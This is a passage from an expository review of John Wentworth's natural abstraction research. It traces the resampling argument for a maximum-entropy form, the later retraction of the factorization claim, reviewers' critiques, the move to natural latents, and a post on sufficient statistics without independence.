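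One reader worried that the result depends on the observer. The reader argued that a person redraws patches of a gear only in imagination, using a prior distribution, so people with different priors might find different abstractions. In reply to another comment, Wentworth explained that he was working with a "God's eye" model of the world, and that an agent inside it could usefully measure only the natural abstractions. He planned to take up the agent's point of view later.

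Resampling gives a single summary for all directions, an advantage over the Telephone Theorem, which may need a different one for each. If information passes through many layers, each layer contains a copy, so redrawing one variable cannot destroy it. The information that survives resampling therefore includes everything that travels far in any direction, and distant parts of the system are independent given that information. Wentworth offered this as an argument at a physics level of rigour and expected the proofs to contain subtle errors.

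The same post introduced the factorization claim, that if the original distribution factors over a graph, so does the distribution of the resampled state given the starting state. For a gear, this would mean that once the overall rotation is known, each patch of metal still interacts directly only with its neighbours. gKPD requires a sparse graph of this kind.

### The resampling argument

*Maxent and Abstractions* combines the two ideas. The starting state $X^0$ takes the place of the parameter $\theta$, the resampled state $X$ takes the place of the data, and the conserved information $F(X)$ is the sufficient statistic. Since both states cover the whole system, Wentworth no longer had to choose two distant parts and sum over everything in between. The argument then has five steps:

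1. After long resampling, $X$ depends on $X^0$ only through $F(X^0)$. This is a standard result for finite systems. For infinite ones Wentworth conjectured it, expecting the usual convergence proofs to carry over.
2. $F$ has far fewer dimensions than $X$. Wentworth assumed this, and a reader of the February post had noted that nothing in it shows such a small $F$ exists.
3. By the factorization claim, $P(x\mid x^0)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},x^0)$. Wentworth had sketched a proof for undirected networks but not for Bayes nets, where he saw "nothing particularly novel involved". He later withdrew this step.
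4. gKPD, which is proved, then gives the exponential form outside a limited set of exception variables.
5. There are no exceptions. Wentworth assumed this "for convenience".

The formula from gKPD still contains factors evaluated at a fixed reference state instead of the prior $P(x)$. Wentworth moved the difference into the features, at the cost of perhaps one extra dimension, and arrived at

$$P(x\mid x^0)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(x)\,e^{\lambda(x^0)\cdot\sum_i f_i(x_i,\,x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})}.$$

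This is the conjectured form, except that the starting state $x^0$ takes the place of the abstraction. Resampling preserves the features, so their average given $x^0$ equals their value in $x^0$.

The argument also conflicts with a condition of gKPD. If resampling preserves $F$ exactly, the final state must have the same value of $F$ as the starting state. The range of possible data then depends on the parameter, as it does for a uniform distribution whose upper end is unknown, and gKPD does not apply. The exponential form can fix $F$ only on average. In physics, a gas whose energy is fixed exactly differs in the same way from one whose energy is fixed only on average. In very large systems the two usually give the same predictions for any small part, so a limiting argument might resolve the conflict, but the post does not give one.

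Wentworth listed different shortcomings. He found the exceptions "annoying", and he had a deeper worry about approximation. In the limit of perfect conservation and infinite distance, resampling and the Telephone Theorem pick out the same abstractions. Real systems conserve information only approximately over finite distances, and he did not know whether the two still agree in that case. He also lacked algorithms fast enough to compare them in large systems. He still thought the resampling argument gave "basically the result we want", at least for abstractions defined by redundancy.

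### What a proof would have made possible

When a reader asked what he would gain if the conjecture were right, Wentworth answered that abstractions would be much easier to compute, and easier to compute with. In the chair with 300 two-state patches, a full table has about $10^{90}$ entries. If each patch has two parents, one component of $f_i$ needs eight numbers per patch, or 2,400 for the whole chair. A program could store these feature functions and a few weights, and search for them directly.

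That would remove the storage problem but only part of the computation, since summing over an exponential family with local features can still be #P-hard. Wentworth hoped that the conserved quantities would help with the rest. Finding them means solving equations instead of summing over every state, and an MCMC program that is given its conserved quantities can handle much larger systems. He also suspected that a direct derivation from maximum entropy would avoid the "awkward" detour through gKPD and give stronger, simpler theorems.

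The practical work went more slowly. In *The Plan* (2022), his annual research review, published around the start of December, Wentworth reported that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by mid-year, but that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. His attempt to find "local" abstractions in an image-generating neural network had gone well, but he had not written it up.

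He was much happier with the theory. He said he now had "a satisfying proof of the maxent form" for systems described by Bayes nets, and that he had new ideas for using it every week or two. He planned to publish the proofs in a paper he hoped would attract complex systems researchers, and to start implementing the algorithms that the form implied.

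## The failed proof and the later assessments, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published a review of Wentworth's work, after talking with him privately and showing him a draft. They reported that, by his own account, the proof of the maxent form he had announced at the end of 2022 was wrong, because it relied on the factorization claim and his proof of that claim was incorrect. He had no other evidence for the maxent form as stated, and put the chance that it was false at 80%. The reviewers wrote that it was now unclear how relevant gKPD was to abstractions, and they suggested in their appendix that readers give it low priority.

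The reviewers reported this as Wentworth's view. He replied to their criticisms in the comments and did not dispute their account of it, but he does not seem to have published his own retraction or explanation of the error.

### Why the factorization claim is not automatic

According to the factorization claim, if each variable in a system depends directly on only a few others, the same holds for the resampled system once we know its starting state. But knowing the starting state means knowing the value of whatever resampling conserves, and fixing a quantity can make independent variables dependent. Two dice thrown separately are independent, but once we learn that they add up to 7, each determines the other. With many variables, fixing the total makes every variable depend on all the rest.

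The dice illustrate the problem but are not a counterexample to the claim, because redrawing two independent dice does not conserve their sum. Adding a third variable produces a counterexample, such as two fair coins and a lamp that is on unless both coins show tails. In the Bayes net, an arrow runs from each coin to the lamp, and no arrow joins the coins. If the lamp starts on, resampling never turns it off, because the coins determine the lamp and a lit lamp rules out two tails. In the long run, the three combinations with at least one head are equally likely. If one coin shows tails, the other must show heads, but if it shows heads, the other shows heads only half the time. The coins have become dependent, which the original net does not allow.

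This may not be the mistake in Wentworth's proof, since neither he nor the reviewers seem to have explained publicly where the proof went wrong. The maxent form can still hold in this example, at least as a limit, even though the factorization claim fails. If we multiply the original probability of each state by $e^{\lambda}$ whenever the lamp is on, and rescale, the result approaches the resampled distribution as $\lambda$ grows. The failure of the factorization claim removed the main argument for the maxent form but did not settle whether the form is correct.

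### Where the small summary comes from

gKPD also needs a sufficient statistic much smaller than the data. Wentworth had sometimes cited the Telephone Theorem as a reason to expect one, and the reviewers objected that the theorem sets no limit on the size of a summary. If every layer in a chain copies a message of a million numbers perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary has a million numbers. With a summary that large, gKPD allows so many exceptions that it may not constrain the system at all.

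Wentworth conceded the point, saying he had been "a bit overexcited" and had made too strong a claim. His intuitions from physics, where conserved quantities are few, had led him to assume that "exactly conserved" implied "low-dimensional" in practice. In hindsight, he thought this was arguably not true in general.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised a sharper version of the objection with Wentworth about a year earlier, and published part of their exchange in his own 2023 review. Wentworth took gKPD to apply whenever the information that makes distant parts independent is small, that is, whenever the parameter $\theta$ is small. Soares answered that the theorem depends on a small summary $G(x)$ of the data, which is a separate and more demanding assumption. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution is a single number, but the smallest sufficient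 statistic for it is the whole sorted sample. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and said he kept forgetting to distinguish the two.

Soares thought that assuming a small $G$ came close to assuming the conclusion. To him, the real puzzle was why the world so often allows such summaries, which gKPD does not address.

The resampling argument closes part of this gap. Resampling is statistically reversible, so the same quantity $F$ summarizes the starting state for predicting the final one and the final state for inferring the starting one. If one summary is small, so is the other, but Wentworth had assumed rather than proved that $F$ is small. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he defended the existence of small summaries by again citing chaos in systems such as gases. Such systems are well understood, and it is uncertain how far the evidence from them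 extends to trees or chairs.

### Infinite limits, formality and experiments

The reviewers also objected that the results hold only in infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases its effect long before it could matter in another galaxy. The limit of infinite distance therefore excludes the gear's rotation, one of Wentworth's own standard examples of an abstraction. Soares found the same problem when he considered windows. One can guess a window's size or tint from other windows, but the theorem Wentworth showed him about such redundant information required infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows.

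gKPD itself is a theorem about finite systems. The trouble lies in the resampling argument, which supplies it only with information that survives forever, and finite systems generally retain none. Wentworth agreed with the reviewers and said he had been working on finite approximations for a couple of months. He later told Jenner that the finite case had "turned out to be more difficult than I expected".

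Whether a system is sparse also depends on how one describes it, and the reviewers raised a related problem for redundancy. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position then carries the information about which side they are on. If we instead describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, resampling can erase that information. Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favours some variables over others, since nobody's senses mix five distant patches of space. Jenner was doubtful, because physicists routinely use centre-of-mass descriptions.

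The reviewers noted that gKPD and the Telephone Theorem had been public for about a year and a half before anyone wrote full proofs, and that the claims about redundancy still had only proof sketches. Wentworth answered that he added formality only when he knew it was the right kind. He did not yet know how to handle finite approximations, so he had written at the level of precision that he expected to survive. He thought academic work puts too much weight on being defensible. Jenner had some sympathy with this but believed that more precision would lead to true results faster. The factorization claim supports Jenner's view, because Wentworth had treated the Bayes net version as routine even though a small example with two coins and a lamp is enough to test it.

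The reviewers were also worried that no major experiment had appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. He replied that he had run simple checks in the summer of 2022 on networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He was still working out the details that determine whether an experiment measures the right thing. The reviewers sketched their own experiment, which would redraw an image of a digit pixel by pixel, many times over, and check whether the digit and the handwriting style survive. That would test whether redundancy picks out recognizable concepts, but it would not test the exponential form.

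Jenner later stood by the criticisms but regretted not making the overall disagreement clearer, since Wentworth's writing had been "wildly more optimistic" than Jenner's own views. Jenner also had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than in 2023.

### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had moved to a different foundation. A natural latent is a variable $\Lambda$ that satisfies two conditions for the parts $X_1,\dots,X_n$ of a system. The parts are independent given $\Lambda$ (mediation), and $\Lambda$ can be recovered from the system when any one part is left out (redundancy). Neither condition refers to an infinite limit, and each has a natural measure of error:

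$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P(X,\Lambda)\,\Big\|\,P(\Lambda)\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)\right)\le\epsilon,\qquad I(\Lambda;X_i\mid X_{\neq i})\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The first quantity, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much predictive accuracy we lose by treating the parts as independent given $\Lambda$. The second is the information part $i$ adds about $\Lambda$ once we know all the other parts. When both errors are zero, the latent is exact.

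In the stick example, someone measures a length $n$ times with independent normal errors. Given the true length, the measurements are independent, so the mediation error is zero. Leaving out one measurement loses about $\frac12\log_2\frac{n}{n-1}$ bits of information about the length. This is 0.007 bits for 100 measurements and less than a millionth of a bit for a million. So the length qualifies as a natural latent with a small, known error, even though endless resampling would erase it.

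These errors add up in a controlled way. Suppose $\Lambda$ approximately mediates between two halves of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another mind uses a discrete summary $\Lambda'$ that either half nearly determines. Then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. If each term on the right is 0.01 bits, then someone who knows $\Lambda$ is at most 0.03 bits short of knowing $\Lambda'$. Guarantees of this kind support the hope that different minds can translate each other's concepts. In his plan update for 2024, Wentworth called poor handling of approximation the biggest earlier problem with his mathematics of abstraction, and wrote that natural latents had basically solved it.

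Natural latents do not restore the exponential form, however, because they identify the information that different parts of a system share without determining the shape of the distribution. If the stick's measurements have Cauchy errors instead of normal ones, the length is still a natural latent, and for large $n$ leaving out one reading loses about the same amount of information, even though Cauchy readings do not form an exponential family.

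In 2025 Alfred Harwood and a colleague found a mistake in the new theory too, in a result about resampling natural latents. They also found counterexamples in which the error exceeded the claimed bound by an arbitrarily large factor. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought it more than 80% likely that the mistake was fatal to a large part of their theory. They soon proved a replacement bound for the redundancy condition, under which the total error from two successive resampling steps is at most the sum of the errors from each step, and hoped it would rescue most of what they needed.

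### The plans since 2023

Wentworth's annual plans show how his approach changed. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes a "pragmascope", which has the same purpose as the "abstraction thermometer" of 2021 but uses a different method. The method was to train a neural network on an environment, search it for structures that tend to match natural abstractions, and translate them into a form people can read. This requires a theory of how networks represent their surroundings, which Wentworth did not yet have, but it does not require the world to follow exponential families.

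The practical results have been modest. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for instance to move one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the project that they came to regard it as a major mistake. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

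*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes natural latents as arguably "the only rigorous foothold on the core problem to date". It lists the Telephone Theorem among the pieces already in place, now stated as the claim that information must be approximately conserved to travel far. It does not mention gKPD or the maxent form. By then Wentworth had shifted his main effort to finding the next foothold, but he had not settled on what it would look like.

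One open problem in the 2025 update is how to sample a system's low-level details given its high-level summary, which the maxent form was meant to make easier. Suppose we know a gear's rotation and temperature and want a realistic arrangement of atoms in one small patch. The atoms inside the patch have to fit the atoms along its edge, so we first need a realistic edge, and Wentworth does not know how to generate one. With the maxent form, a program could have resampled the gear patch by patch from an explicit formula. Natural latents determine what the patch shares with distant parts of the gear but leave its immediate surroundings unspecified.

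Wentworth usually publishes these plans around the end of the year, and none for 2026 seems to have appeared by early December.

### Summaries without independence

The LessWrong post *KPD is a weak obstruction* challenges the original theorem on different grounds. Its author argues that an agent can have all the benefits of sufficient statistics without assuming that data are independent. If so, it might seem that we can infer little about a distribution's form from small summaries, which would undercut gKPD as well.

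The first part of the argument uses symmetry: if the order of the data does not matter to an agent, it can work with the count, the sum, the sum of squares and sums of higher powers. These totals add across batches, so the agent can discard each batch after updating them. For {3, 12, 4, 9} the first three totals are 4, 28 and 250, for {15, 4, 8} they are 3, 27 and 305, and for the combined data they are 7, 55 and 555. But to recover everything about $n$ measurements, the agent generally needs powers up to $n$, which saves no space. The post gets compression by assuming that the first few powers are enough. For independent, identically distributed data that meet KPD's other conditions, this assumption already implies an exponential family, so symmetry alone does not avoid the theorem.

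The second part constructs models that do avoid it. Ordinary maximum entropy finds the distribution closest to a reference distribution $q$, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those with given average values of some statistics $T$. The post replaces that divergence with others from a broader class, and the solutions take the form

$$p(x\mid\lambda)=q(x)\,\varphi\big(\lambda\cdot T(x)\big).$$

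The function $\varphi$ is exponential for the usual divergence and can be a power law for others. In every case, $\lambda$ interacts with the data only through $T(x)$, so $T$ is a sufficient statistic of fixed length, whether or not the measurements are independent.

A familiar distribution shows how this is possible. Let each of $n$ readings be $x_i=z_i/(w\sqrt\beta)$, where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal errors, $w$ is one unseen standard normal factor that all the readings share, and $\beta$ is the unknown parameter. Their joint density is proportional to

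$$\frac{\beta^{n/2}}{\left(1+\beta\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{(n+1)/2}}.$$

Each reading on its own has a Cauchy distribution, yet the sum of squares is sufficient for any $n$. The samples {3, 4} and {0, 5} therefore carry the same information about $\beta$, which would not be true of independent Cauchy readings.

These models do not contradict gKPD, because they fail its sparsity condition. Suppose that $q$ treats the variables as independent and that $T(x)=\sum_i g(x_i)$. If two variables $x_i$ and $x_j$ never appear in the same factor of a distribution, the mixed second derivative of its log density must be zero. Here that derivative is

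$$(\ln\varphi)''\,\big(\lambda\cdot g'(x_i)\big)\big(\lambda\cdot g'(x_j)\big).$$

Apart from trivial cases, it vanishes everywhere only if $\ln\varphi$ is linear, which makes $\varphi$ an exponential. In any other model of this kind, every variable interacts directly with every other, so each Markov blanket is the whole rest of the system and gKPD places no constraint on the model. These models do not contradict the original theorem either, because it assumes independence and so does not apply to them.

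If we count the hidden factor $w$ as one of the variables, the readings depend on one another only through $w$, and each contributes a factor proportional to $|w|\sqrt\beta\,e^{-\beta w^2x_i^2/2}$. This is the exponential form again, with $w^2x_i^2$ as a local feature, although gKPD does not guarantee it because $w$ is connected to every reading. So the same system can have the exponential form or lack it, depending on which variables we include.

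A reader of the post asked what property of real systems would single out these models, given that many other distributions also have sufficient statistics. The author pointed to symmetries weaker than independence and to power laws, which are common in nature. The author also claimed that exponential families do not allow power laws. That is too strong, because a Pareto distribution with a known minimum is a power law and also an exponential family, with feature $\ln x$.
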